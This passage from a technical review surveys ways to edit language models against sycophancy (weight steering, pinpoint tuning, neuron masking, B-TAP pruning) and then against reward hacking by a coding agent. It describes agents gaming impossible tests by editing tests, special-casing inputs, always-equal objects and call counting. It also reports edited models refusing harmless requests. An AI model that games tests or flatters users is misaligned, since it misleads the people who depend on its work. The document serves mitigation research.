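Subtraction cancels only what the two fine-tunes share. If the flattering answers in the example were also longer than the candid ones, the two changes might be (3, 3) and (1, −1). The difference would then be (2, 4), and removing it would shorten the answers as well. Persona vectors have the same problem. Accidental differences between two training runs don't cancel either, and a large k magnifies them.

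The method also assumes that the effects of weight changes add linearly. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that weights interact nonlinearly and that combining task vectors works only if they occupy roughly separate parts of weight space. Perin and colleagues used k = 4 for sycophancy in Llama and k = 10 in Qwen, so they moved the weights by several times the distance between the two trained copies, to a region where nothing in training had tested the model's behavior.

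Removing sycophancy this way did no visible harm, but edits against other traits sometimes did severe damage. Removing hallucination from Llama with contrastive weight steering lowered its GSM8K score from 77.1% to 0.3%. Removing the "evil" trait from Qwen lowered its GSM8K score from 78.5% to 15.7%, while MMLU fell by less than a point, which is another reason not to rely on MMLU alone. Removing evil and sycophancy from Qwen together left a sycophancy score of 30.1, compared with 5.8 when only sycophancy was removed. Some of this damage may be avoidable. Perin and colleagues chose the edit strength, k, that best *added* each trait, then reversed the sign. A developer who wanted to remove a trait would tune k for removal and would probably have rejected these edits.

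Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, handle shared content differently. They compare task vectors from several fine-tunes, find the directions in weight space that all of them use, and subtract only what is unique to the unwanted one. This reduced toxicity by 47% on the ToxiGen benchmark and preserved performance on general knowledge tasks, whereas subtracting the whole toxic task vector lowered that performance. This suggests that subtracting shared content causes collateral damage and that it is worth removing that content from the task vector first, though they tested toxicity rather than sycophancy.

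### Pinpoint tuning and its random control

The idea of training only the parts of a model responsible for sycophancy predates *A Few Bad Neurons*. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, studied models that abandon a correct answer when the user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" To find the attention heads responsible, they replaced each head's output with its output on a prompt in which the user agreed, and measured how much this reduced the model's probability of apologising. In Llama-2-13B, about 4% of the heads had a noticeable effect. Disabling the top heads one after another reduced the apology rate from 100% to 18%.

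They then fine-tuned only the top 64 heads, on dialogues in which the model keeps its correct answers and corrects its wrong ones. The share of correct answers that the model kept when challenged rose from 18.9% to 86.7%, compared with 84.1% when they fine-tuned the whole model on the same data. GSM8K accuracy rose from 33.9% to 35.5%, while full fine-tuning lowered it to 25.3%. The tuned model still changed some of its answers when challenged. It lost some correct ones, but its overall accuracy was about 47% before the challenge and 48% after, so it must have corrected at least as many wrong ones.

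Chen and colleagues also included a control that many later papers lack. In five runs, they trained 64 randomly chosen heads, and the model kept an average of 74.1% of its correct answers when challenged. Training random heads therefore gave about four fifths of the improvement. The heads picked by the search gave better and more consistent results, but most of the effect came from the training data rather than the search.

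The search may not explain the lack of side effects either. The researchers also applied LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, without selecting heads. The model kept its general abilities just as well, scoring 37.9% on GSM8K, and kept 79.7% of its correct answers. So a model can keep its abilities even if nobody has located the behaviour. But changing fewer weights was not enough on its own. When the researchers kept a random 1.3% of the changes from full fine-tuning and scaled them up to compensate, GSM8K accuracy still fell to 26.9%.

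A replication in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) confirms that the search finds relevant heads. When the researchers zeroed the 32 highest-ranked heads, the model put 43% of the weight on the sycophantic reply, compared with 59% when they zeroed 32 random heads. But this comparison only tests disabling heads, so it does not show that *training* the chosen ones works better.

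Pinpoint tuning also transferred poorly. On the Perez benchmark, Chen and colleagues' tuned model sided with the user 81.3% of the time on average, down from 83.5%.

### Training three per cent of the neurons

*A Few Bad Neurons* moves from attention heads to the other main component of a transformer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which process each word separately. O'Brien and colleagues used the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They took questions from public collections and had Google's Gemini answer each one twice, once normally and once after a user had stated a false belief. In one example, the user claims that an expert panel regards the German Expressionist group Die Brücke as Impressionists, and the sycophantic answer agrees.

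They ran these texts through the model and used existing sparse autoencoders to turn the activations of several MLP blocks into features. On these features they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives each feature a weight and adds up the results to predict whether an answer is sycophantic. The autoencoder's decoder, which normally turns features back into activations, then converted the probe's weights into one score per neuron. The researchers ranked the neurons from all selected layers together and kept the top ones that made up 20% of the total score. This came to 3.2% of the neurons in the 2B model and 2.8% in the 9B model. ("Neuron" here seems to mean one coordinate of what enters and leaves an MLP block, rather than one of the hidden units inside it, as the word usually does.)

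The last step was ordinary fine-tuning on prompts that contain a false belief, paired with candid answers. A mask set the gradient to zero everywhere except at the selected neurons, so only their weights changed. An extra term in the training objective penalised outputs that moved far from the original model's.

The table compares this method with pinpoint tuning and with a variant that trained the probe on raw activations. The first three columns give the percentage of answers that sided with the user on the Perez questions. The last two give Syco-Bench scores for how far the model's position shifts with the user's and how readily it accepts delusional statements. In every column, a higher number means more sycophancy.

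| Model | Edit | Language research | Philosophy | Politics | Mirroring | Delusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 91.3 | 90.4 | 50.2 | 4.39 | 2.90 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Neurons chosen with SAE | 50.0 | 50.2 | 79.6 | 2.68 | 3.30 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Neurons chosen from raw activations | 50.3 | 54.0 | 86.4 | 2.35 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Pinpoint tuning | 89.8 | 90.4 | 50.1 | 4.34 | 2.50 |
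| Gemma 2 9B | None | 98.6 | 98.7 | 74.2 | 4.25 | 3.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Neurons chosen with SAE | 83.4 | 60.8 | 86.1 | 1.80 | 3.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Neurons chosen from raw activations | 79.9 | 69.6 | 92.2 | 1.51 | 2.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Pinpoint tuning | 98.7 | 99.3 | 74.0 | 3.64 | 2.30 |

The drops in sycophancy on language research and philosophy are much larger than those from pinpoint tuning. On politics, however, the edit made both models more sycophantic. The smaller one went from almost perfectly neutral to siding with the user four times in five. O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless list politics among the tests where sycophancy fell. Both models also became more accepting of delusions.

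O'Brien and colleagues did not test general abilities such as knowledge, maths, coding or fluency, so it is hard to say whether the improvements are real. They left this out although they aimed to preserve general capability and warn that training so few neurons can cause catastrophic forgetting. The 2B model scored almost exactly 50%, as a neutral model would, but a damaged model that always picked the same letter would score about the same if the agreeing answer is A as often as B.

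O'Brien and colleagues also report no control with randomly chosen neurons or with a model fully fine-tuned on the same data. The synthetic-data and pinpoint baselines used different training examples, so better data could explain the whole advantage. The only check on the selection is the variant with raw activations. They report that its probe gave high weights to quite different neurons, yet the results were similar, and better on several tests of the 9B model. Random heads achieved most of the effect in pinpoint tuning, so the choice of neurons may not matter much here either.

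### Does it help to know where to edit?

Several results suggest that sycophancy is better edited in attention than in the MLP blocks. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that steering attention heads lowered the rate of switching to a wrong answer from 40.7% to 34.4% in one model and from 51.7% to 25.0% in another, while steering MLP blocks sometimes made it worse. Perin and colleagues found that their weight edit gave weaker control and less coherent text in MLP blocks than in attention layers, although they tested this by strengthening traits. When Chen and colleagues trained one MLP block along with their 64 heads, accuracy before any challenge fell from 47.0% to 43.6%. However, they trained the whole block, and suggested that single neurons might be a better unit. Knowing which type of component to edit may therefore help even where ranking individual neurons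 adds little.

Contrastive weight steering can also be limited to the parts of a model that contribute most to a behavior. In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) did this to make models refuse harmful requests. They traced which MLP outputs contribute most to a refusal, then fine-tuned one copy of the model to refuse and one to comply, changing only the selected weights, usually less than 5% of the model. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on the same kind of weights without the selection.

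In Llama-3.1-8B, both versions refused about 85% of requests for help with crime, but the unrestricted edit also refused 15.4% of harmless requests, compared with 2.6% for the restricted one. For sexual content, both refused about 64% of harmful requests, but the restricted edit refused more of the harmless ones, 7.2% compared with 3.8%. Kasliwal and colleagues attribute the overall gain in precision to the selection, but in these results the benefit depends on the category.

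## Zeroing a thousand weights that support sycophancy

Pinpoint tuning and *A Few Bad Neurons* both retrained the parts of the model they had selected, which made it hard to tell whether the selection or the training data produced the effect. Pruning avoids this problem because it involves no training. One picks individual weights and sets them to zero. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, did this to 1,000 weights in Llama-3.1-8B and 1,000 in Qwen2.5-7B, about one in ten million. (Itai Shapira also led the theoretical work on preference training discussed earlier, with different co-authors.)

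The pruned models were less sycophantic and kept most of their other abilities, but they became less willing to accept correct information from reliable sources. The researchers had suspected something like this, because they think a model that gives in to a user's false belief is overdoing something useful. They call the useful behavior in-context updating, which means revising an answer based on information in the prompt.

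### Choosing the weights

The method is called behaviour-targeted attribution and pruning (B-TAP), and it starts from examples of the behaviour to be removed. Let ℓ be the model's loss on one sycophantic answer, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives that answer. A higher loss means a less likely answer. The gradient ∂ℓ/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as a weight w increases. Setting w to zero changes it by −w, so the loss changes by approximately

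−w · ∂ℓ/∂w

If w = 0.2 and the gradient is −0.5, removing the weight should raise the loss by 0.1, which makes the sycophantic answer about 10% less likely. If the gradient were +0.5, removing it should lower the loss by 0.1 and make the model more sycophantic. The weight's pruning score is the average of this predicted change in loss over all the examples.

A second set of examples shows behaviour that should stay the same. B-TAP calculates the preservation score by averaging the absolute value of the same quantity over these examples. Suppose removing a weight would raise the loss by 0.1 on half of them and lower it by 0.1 on the other half. An ordinary average would be zero, although removing the weight would disturb every answer. The average of the absolute values is 0.1, which marks the weight as one to keep.

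In every attention and MLP matrix, Shapira and colleagues first protected the 0.005% of weights with the highest preservation scores, which is 800 weights in a matrix of 16 million. They ranked the remaining weights by pruning score within each matrix, so that matrices with larger scores would not dominate, and zeroed the 1,000 highest-ranked weights in the whole model. The scores treat each weight separately and can miss weights that matter only in combination, so the researchers used them only to select weights and measured all effects on the pruned model.

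The pruning set contained 512 multiple-choice questions on science and common sense that the model had answered correctly on its own before giving in to the user. In half, the user suggested a wrong option, and in the other half, the user only doubted the right one. The preservation set contained 256 general instructions and 256 factual questions with no user opinion. Neither set included a correct suggestion or a claim from anyone other than the user, so any effect on how the model responds to those would be a side effect.

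### Effects on sycophancy and general abilities

The table shows the percentage of new questions on which the model gave in to the user. "Random" means zeroing 1,000 other weights of similar size in the same matrices. "Prompt" is an instruction to avoid being overly agreeable and to check the user's claims before agreeing.

| Model | Test | Original | Pruned | Random | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
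| Llama | Same wordings | 57.4 | 37.5 | 57.4 | 21.8 |
| Llama | More natural wordings | 54.2 | 35.7 | 54.2 | 27.0 |
| Llama | New dataset | 58.9 | 39.0 | 58.9 | 17.2 |
| Llama | User wants an answer to be true | 57.7 | 38.7 | 57.5 | 4.3 |
| Llama | User objects to the model's answer | 84.7 | 48.6 | 84.7 | 25.1 |
| Llama | User adds a reason | 89.7 | 55.4 | 89.3 | 79.2 |
| Qwen | Same wordings | 51.3 | 29.4 | 50.8 | 48.3 |
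| Qwen | More natural wordings | 53.5 | 31.6 | 53.4 | 48.9 |
| Qwen | New dataset | 52.4 | 31.7 | 52.4 | 50.7 |
| Qwen | User wants an answer to be true | 73.6 | 36.0 | 73.1 | 41.8 |
| Qwen | User objects to the model's answer | 38.1 | 14.8 | 37.9 | 31.9 |
| Qwen | User adds a reason | 72.1 | 45.5 | 72.6 | 70.1 |

Pruning typically removed between a third and a half of the sycophancy, and it worked about as well on unfamiliar kinds of pressure as on familiar ones. Pruning random weights had almost no effect. This is much stronger evidence that the choice of weights matters than pinpoint tuning gave for its choice of attention heads, since tuning random heads achieved most of the improvement. Still, the pruned Llama model gave in on more than a third of the questions in every test.

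In Llama, the prompt reduced sycophancy more than pruning did, except when the user added a reason. But the prompt also lowered the model's MMLU score from 57.0% to 35.9% and its TriviaQA score from 62.4% to 37.2%. After pruning, these scores were 57.7% and 61.6%. In Qwen, pruning reduced sycophancy more than either of the two prompts did in ten of twelve tests. It also slightly lowered the model's scores, from 67.9% to 64.3% on MMLU and from 40.9% to 37.2% on a Python programming test, while random pruning left both about the same.

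Shapira and colleagues also trained a linear probe to detect sycophantic answers. It was 99% accurate on the kind of example it was trained on, but when the user objected after the model had answered, its accuracy fell to 51%, no better than guessing. The probe still tended to give sycophantic answers higher scores, but its threshold was wrong for the new situation. An edit triggered by a detector could fail in the same way.

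### Corrections from reliable sources

The researchers then gave the pruned models claims from sources described as reliable, such as a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool. Some claims were false, and others corrected a mistake the model had made. The models changed their answers less often in nearly every condition, whether the change would have helped or hurt.

The change in log-odds is a finer measure. The odds of an answer are the probability that the model chooses it divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Before pruning, a user's false suggestion raised the log-odds of the wrong answer by 5.59 in Llama, which multiplies the odds by about 270. After pruning, the increase was 3.63, a factor of about 38. A wrong answer that started at 1% would rise to 73% in the original model and to 28% in the pruned one.

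| Claim | Llama: original | Llama: pruned | Change | Qwen: original | Qwen: pruned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | −35% | 16.37 | 9.42 | −42% |
| Reliable source suggests a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | −40% | 24.97 | 15.91 | −36% |
| User suggests the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | −50% | 19.06 | 13.29 | −30% |
| Reliable source suggests the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | −53% | 24.86 | 18.72 | −25% |

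In Llama, the edit reduced the influence of correct suggestions from reliable sources more than that of the users' false suggestions it was meant to counter. In Qwen it was somewhat selective, reducing the influence of users' false suggestions by 42% and of correct suggestions from reliable sources by 25%. Qwen's remaining shift of 18.72 is still very large, so many of its answers may not have changed.

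The pruned models could still learn from examples in their prompts. Shapira and colleagues gave them classification tasks with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", whose meanings the models had to work out from a few examples. After pruning, Llama's accuracy went from 90% to 88% on one task and from 42% to 43% on the other, while Qwen's rose on both. Each task had only 100 questions, so the test could miss a small loss, but a general failure to learn from context is unlikely.

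The researchers also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinion in any prompt. Of the 1,000 weights selected this way, 38.8% in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen were also in the sycophancy set. Two random selections from billions of weights would share almost none. When they reran the sycophancy selection with different examples, about 85% of the weights reappeared in Llama and 70% in Qwen, which is roughly the most overlap one could expect. A selection based on trivia questions shared only about 1% with the sycophancy set.

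However, the trivia questions were open-ended, while both other selections used multiple-choice questions with a remark about one of the options. Some of the shared weights may therefore help the model handle that format rather than evaluate a claim. Multiple-choice questions with an irrelevant remark would have been a closer control.

### Does the model defer to the user or to the claim?

If sycophancy is mainly a bid for approval, a model's answer should depend on who makes a claim and who will read the answer. Shapira and colleagues tested this with four commercial models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, and the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6. They took difficult multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly and added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong answer.

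The models followed experts, reference works and tools more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. But an unsupported claim had more effect when it came from the user than from a friend or another person.

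In another test, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief swayed the models about as much in both cases. The models could answer questions about who would see their reply, so they probably hadn't just overlooked the instruction. These results don't rule out that preference training taught the models to agree, because a habit learned by pleasing people may persist even when the user won't see the answer.

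The researchers also compared how readily each model accepted suggestions from users and from credible sources. Half of the questions were now ones the model had got wrong, paired with a suggestion of the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions from users and 27% of those from credible sources, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. A test of sycophancy alone would favour Opus 5. But if the two halves count equally, Opus 5 accepted at most 54% of the correct suggestions from credible sources, and Sonnet 5 accepted at least 96% of the false ones. Shapira and colleagues would not necessarily fault Sonnet 5 for this, because they judge an update by the support available at the time, and a reliable source can be wrong.

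Opus 5 may be more confident in its answers, which would make it harder to sway no matter who is speaking, so the researchers compared each model with itself, with and without instructions to be less sycophantic. The instructions mentioned only the user, but the models also became less willing to follow other sources. Across the commercial models, the drop in following the user and the drop in following other sources had a correlation of 0.87.

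*BASIL* (2025) offers another reason to measure both behaviours. It compares how far models change their beliefs with the change Bayes' rule requires. Sycophancy increased the error of models that already reacted too strongly to evidence, but usually reduced the error of those that reacted too weakly, because the social pressure pushed them in the right direction. Removing sycophancy from a model that reacts too weakly to evidence could therefore make its answers less accurate.

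### Kinds of sycophancy

All of these tests concern factual sycophancy, in which a model endorses a false claim because the user seems to believe it. They do not cover feedback sycophancy, in which the model is too positive about the user's work, or social sycophancy, in which it validates the user's personal judgments or moral views too readily. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a definition that covers all three, in which the user gives a cue that invites agreement, the model moves toward it, and the response gives up independent judgment or leaves out a needed correction. The response need not contain a factual error, and warmth or sincere agreement alone does not count.

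Pruning against factual sycophancy did not clearly reduce the other kinds. The share of overly positive feedback rose from 49.4% to 49.9% in Llama and from 42.2% to 47.9% in Qwen. Scores on the ELEPHANT benchmark of sycophantic advice fell by only about one point. Random pruning changed Llama's share of overly positive feedback by 5 points, so differences of this size are weak evidence of an effect. The instruction to be less agreeable lowered that share to 25.3% in Llama and 29.1% in Qwen, though such an instruction may just make a model harsher.

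Shapira and colleagues report no consistent evidence that the three kinds of sycophancy share a mechanism. This does not show that the mechanisms are separate, because they selected weights only for factual sycophancy. Still, a developer who wanted to prevent the flattery seen in the GPT-4o update could not rely on an edit that stops a model from changing its answers in a quiz.

### The same trade-off with other methods

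Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found a similar side effect when they trained models to resist pressure. They tested four small open models on four datasets. They measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects without evidence ("unsupported yielding") and how often it corrects a wrong answer after seeing a relevant note ("rational updating").

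They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Training only against yielding reduced it in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in 9 of those 12 the model also corrected its mistakes less often. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B yielded 33 percentage points less often on a fact-checking dataset but corrected its mistakes about 50 points less often. On a dataset about little-known people and works, however, the same model yielded less often and corrected its mistakes more often.

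Training on both goals together helped. For Llama-3.1-8B on the fact-checking dataset, yielding fell by 26 points and updating no longer got worse. Ma and colleagues still found a trade-off in 7 of the 16 combinations. Three of these involved Qwen3-8B, which had rarely yielded before.

They also looked for the parts of each model responsible for the two behaviours. On one dataset, between 32 and 45 of the 50 most important neurons for yielding were also among the 50 most important for updating. The cosine similarity between the corresponding steering directions ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across all models and datasets. But the researchers found both the neurons and the directions by comparing conversations with and without a second message, so part of the similarity may reflect the presence of that message, whatever it says.

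Ma and colleagues then tried to separate the two directions by removing from each its component along the other. With a cosine of 0.6, this leaves a vector four fifths as long as the original. They counted a steering setting as selective if it improved updating without increasing yielding. The number of selective settings rose from 5 to 10 out of 36, although it fell from 2 to 1 in Llama-3.1-8B. The gain is modest and comes from a single multiple-choice dataset.

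### Can sycophancy be separated from warranted updating?

Shapira and colleagues did not try to preserve updating. They deliberately left reliable corrections out of the preservation set to test for a side effect, so the pruning experiment doesn't show that sycophancy and updating are impossible to separate. A developer could add such corrections and select the weights again, or zero only the weights that do not appear in both selections. The researchers did neither, so it is unclear how much sycophancy such an edit would still remove.

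B-TAP has separated other behaviours more cleanly. Orgad, Wei and colleagues introduced the method in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (April 2026) to study how models comply with harmful requests. They collected harmful answers from models whose safeguards they had bypassed, then zeroed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights. Harmful answers became much rarer, while most general abilities survived. Zeroing weights selected with examples of malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, but these weights hardly overlapped with those selected for trivia questions.

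Even this edit made the pruned models worse at following instructions and led them to refuse some harmless requests, including questions about personal finance. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the old behaviour. Shapira and colleagues report no comparable relearning test for sycophancy. When Orgad and colleagues tried to remove factual knowledge with the same method, they could not separate it from other abilities.

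How selectively a behaviour can be removed also seems to depend on training. Orgad and colleagues examined successive versions of OLMo 3 7B and found that harmful answers became easier to remove selectively as safety training progressed, especially from the preference-training stage onward. They did not run a controlled experiment to isolate the effect of safety training. If safety training did cause the change, the overlap between sycophancy and updating may reflect how developers have trained current models, and different training might reduce it.

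Two training studies on the same models that Shapira and colleagues pruned support this possibility. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B on dialogues in which it should sometimes keep its answer and sometimes change it. The share of correct answers it kept under misleading arguments rose from 27% to 62%, while the share of wrong answers it corrected stayed at about 60%. When they trained it only to resist, it corrected only 19% of its wrong answers. The balanced model seemed to decide by comparing how plausible it found the two answers. This works for trivia but would not help when a reliable source reports something the model finds implausible.

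Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to take the source into account. Their questions have two possible answers. Let p be the probability that the evidence gives to the model's first answer, and r the probability that a source is right. If the source contradicts the model, Bayes' rule changes the odds of the first answer to

p/(1 − p) · (1 − r)/r

These odds are below 1 exactly when r is greater than p, so the model should switch only then. If a source is right 75% of the time, the model should abandon an answer it holds with 70% confidence but keep one it holds with 80%.

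Yang and Yeung first trained the model on examples that rewarded resisting pressure and accepting testimony, regardless of how reliable the source was. As they gave more weight to accepting testimony, the model's rate of following reliable sources rose from 0% to 97%, but its rate of rejecting a source no better than a coin toss fell from 85% to 0%. No setting made the model handle both kinds of source well. Ma and colleagues found much the same trade-off.

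Yang and Yeung then trained the model on examples that stated the source's reliability and rewarded the correct decision. After training, it always followed the reliable sources and rejected the unreliable ones on familiar wordings. It resisted bare pressure about 74% of the time, up from 16%. On the harder questions that required comparing r with p, it made the right decision 84% of the time, up from 64%. Llama-3.1-8B, which they tested only on these harder questions, reached 87%.

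The task is artificial because real sources rarely come with an accurate reliability figure. The trained model also relied on whatever figure a source gave for itself, even when an independent audit contradicted that figure, so a dishonest source could exploit the model.

Both studies suggest that a model can treat good and bad claims differently despite the overlap in weights. But they used further training on balanced examples, which changes far more than a thousand weights. Nobody has yet shown that a small, localized edit can do the same. The most direct test would be to repeat the pruning with reliable corrections in the preservation set.

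## Suppressing reward hacking while a coding agent runs

Sycophancy is hard to remove cleanly, partly because someone has to decide when agreement is warranted. Reward hacking in programming is easier to judge because researchers can write tests that no honest program could pass. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) used such tests to study steering in a coding agent, a model that edits files, runs commands and reads the results over many steps. Steering almost eliminated the cheating, with no clear loss of programming ability, but a written instruction did nearly as well.

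### Tests that only cheating can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and had a language model alter the tests so that they contradict the task descriptions. Suppose a correct function returns 4 for the input 2. In the "one-off" version, the test requires 5 instead. In the "conflicting" version, one test requires 4 and another requires 5. The agent's instructions are to follow the written description and leave the tests alone, so it can pass only by cheating.

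Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated in four ways. Some edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected outputs. Some returned an object that compares as equal to anything. Others counted how often the function had been called and returned a different answer the second time, which passes even contradictory tests. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, which involve repairing real software projects, but on only 2.9% of those based on LiveCodeBench, which are short and self-contained.

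Meek and colleagues used the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks and an open model, Qwen3.5-27B. They started with 103 transcripts, one per task, and 42 of them ended in a successful hack. The transcripts ran to as many as 120 turns and about 80,000 tokens (words or word fragments). There are so few transcripts because each took about three hours to produce on one graphics processor.

They used 24 of the 42 hacking transcripts to find directions and 8 to choose settings. The test set was the remaining 10 tasks plus 20 on which the model had not cheated. The agent attempted each test task twice, giving 60 runs per setting. It also attempted the original, uncorrupted versions twice, to check whether steering had made it worse at programming.

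### Three ways to find a direction

The simplest direction is a difference in means. A judge model labelled each roughly sentence-long segment of the transcripts as hacking, declining to hack, or neither. A declining segment might reject a trick as cheating or accept that an honest solution will fail the tests. For each of the two classes, Meek and colleagues computed

v = average over transcripts of [mean activation in the class − mean activation in the rest of the transcript]

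They scaled both vectors to length 1, subtracted the declining vector from the hacking vector, and scaled the result to length 1 again to get the hacking direction, u.

Comparing hacking with declining should be more precise than comparing hacking with everything else, because both usually happen late in the model's reasoning, when it is about to act. The two vectors had a cosine of 0.35. If they were (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), subtracting one from the other would cancel the shared first coordinate and leave only the second. In the real vectors, the shared part does not cancel quite completely. Steering away from hacking therefore also moves the activations somewhat towards those seen just before the model acts, which may encourage the agent to finish and submit. That is desirable when a task is impossible but could make the agent give up too early on a hard one.

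The second vector came from training. Meek and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted only the vector, so that adding it made hacking sentences less likely and honest ones more likely. The training data consisted of 108 sentences, from 13 transcripts, in which the model committed to a hack. They paired each with six honest alternatives, in which the model refuses to cheat and decides to hand in its honest work even if the tests can't be passed. If L is the loss on one sentence, the training minimises

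sum over sentences of max(0, L − 5)²

A sentence stops contributing to training once its loss falls below 5. For an honest sentence, a loss of 5 means the model gives the whole sentence a probability of about 0.7%, which is high for one exact wording. Without this limit, training could keep lowering the loss on a few sentences until the steered model became incoherent.

The third vector uses a written specification. Meek and colleagues wrote nine principles against reward hacking, such as reporting an impossible task instead of gaming the tests. They added these to the system prompt, asked the agent to cite them, and collected 146 new transcripts on tasks outside the test set. The vector is the average activation when the model cites a principle minus the average over the rest of its reasoning. Adding the vector is meant to make the model reason as if it were consulting the specification.

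### Adding, capping and flooring

All three vectors have length 1 when applied, and all the edits act at layer 35 on the tokens of the model's reasoning. Let p = v·h be the projection, the position of the activation h along the vector v. The edits are

addition: h ← h + s·v, so p becomes p + s

cap: h ← h − max(0, p − τ)·v, so p becomes the smaller of p and τ

floor: h ← h + max(0, τ − p)·v, so p becomes the larger of p and τ

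where s is the strength and τ the threshold. With a cap at τ = 3, a projection of 5 becomes 3 and a projection of 2 stays at 2. If most tokens project below 3, the cap leaves most of the model's reasoning unchanged. Addition with s = −2 would also turn the 5 into 3, but it would turn the 2 into 0 and shift every other token by the same amount. A floor at 3 would leave the 5 alone and raise the 2 to 3.

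Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) introduced activation capping in *The Assistant Axis* for a different purpose. They compared a model's activations when it acted as an assistant with its activations when it played characters such as a ghost or a trickster, and called the average difference the Assistant Axis. Models tended to drift away from the assistant end in emotional conversations and in discussions of their own nature, and were more likely to give harmful answers when they did. To limit this drift, the researchers kept the activations' projection onto the axis from falling below a minimum, which Meek and colleagues would call a floor.

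Lu and colleagues set the minimum at the 25th percentile of the projections in a large set of responses. To get a useful effect, they had to apply it at several adjacent layers, 8 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Applying the minimum reduced harmful answers to prompts that ask the model to play a harmful character by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. They chose the best setting using these same tests, so the figures are probably slightly optimistic.

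Meek and colleagues tried a cap because brief peaks in the projection along u predicted a hack better than a high average over the transcript did, and a cap cuts off peaks. However, the successful thresholds for u ranged from 0 down to −16, and a lower threshold changes more tokens, so the strongest caps may be less selective than the example suggests. They measured each edit by its average push over all tokens, which doesn't show what share of tokens changed.

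### Results on the coding tasks

The table shows selected results, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets. "Honest" means the run on a corrupted task ended with an honest submission. "Solved" refers to the original tasks.

| Edit | Hacked | Honest | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% (18–37) | 60% | 75% (65–83) |
| Written specification only | 2% (0–7) | 78% | 77% (67–84) |
| Hacking direction, added at −6 | 0% (0–4) | 78% | 77% (67–84) |
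| Hacking direction, capped at −8 | 3% (1–10) | 72% | 77% (67–84) |
| Hacking direction, capped at −16 | 0% (0–4) | 85% | 73% (63–82) |
| Optimised vector, added at 16 | 0% (0–4) | 92% | 82% (72–88) |
| Optimised vector, capped at −12 | 0% (0–4) | 75% | 65% (54–74) |
| Specification vector, added at 8 | 3% (1–10) | 80% | 72% (61–80) |
| Specification vector, floor at 16.5 | 10% (5–18) | 58% | 73% (63–82) |

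Steering reduced hacking. The unsteered agent hacked in 16 of 60 runs, while several steered versions hacked in none. For the best edits, the upper end of the interval for the hacking rate is 4%. Flooring the specification vector worked less well, leaving a hacking rate of at least 10% at every threshold.

The rise from 75% to 82% solved, or from 45 runs to 49, is small enough to be due to chance. It is less than one standard error if the runs are treated as independent, and the intervals overlap widely. Meek and colleagues also tried 20 steering settings, and the best of 20 noisy scores will usually look good. A weak floor on the specification vector also reached 82%, though it barely reduced hacking. Averaged over all 20 settings, the agent solved 73% of the original tasks, close to the unsteered rate.

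With 60 runs per setting, the same noise could easily hide a true drop of ten percentage points. Capping the optimised vector lowered the solve rate at all three thresholds, to between 63% and 70%. None of these drops is conclusive on its own, but together they suggest that this edit did some damage. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) gives a more general reason for caution, since only 37.5% of the steering settings chosen to reduce a model's capabilities by at most 1% stayed within that limit on new tests. With a 3% limit, 72.7% did.

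Capping didn't show the expected advantage over addition. With the hacking direction, both methods could eliminate hacking, and their solve rates were about the same. Hassani and colleagues had found that subtracting a constant amount of a sycophancy direction made their models worse at maths, while a conditional edit mostly avoided this. Here, constant addition did no visible harm, even over long runs of reasoning and tool use. Capping may still do less harm to abilities that these programming tasks don't measure.

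The edits did not include a random vector, so it is unclear from these results alone how much of the effect depends on the direction. *Breaking Bad* (2026) includes this control in a similar experiment. Steering against a direction for how badly a task is going lowered an agent's hacking rate from 97% to 39%. Steering against desperation lowered it to 64%, and steering against nostalgia, chosen as an unrelated emotion, still lowered it to 83%. A random vector left the rate unchanged. Most of the effect therefore seems specific to the direction, and some hacking may start when the agent registers that an honest attempt is failing.

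### Transfer to other tasks

Meek and colleagues also tested the vectors on *School of Reward Hacks*, a dataset of requests that include the scoring method and leave an obvious way to game it, such as stuffing an essay with the keywords that earn points. They took 400 requests in ordinary language and used 91 to reset the thresholds and strengths, because the projections were distributed differently than in coding. They then tested the edits on the other 309.

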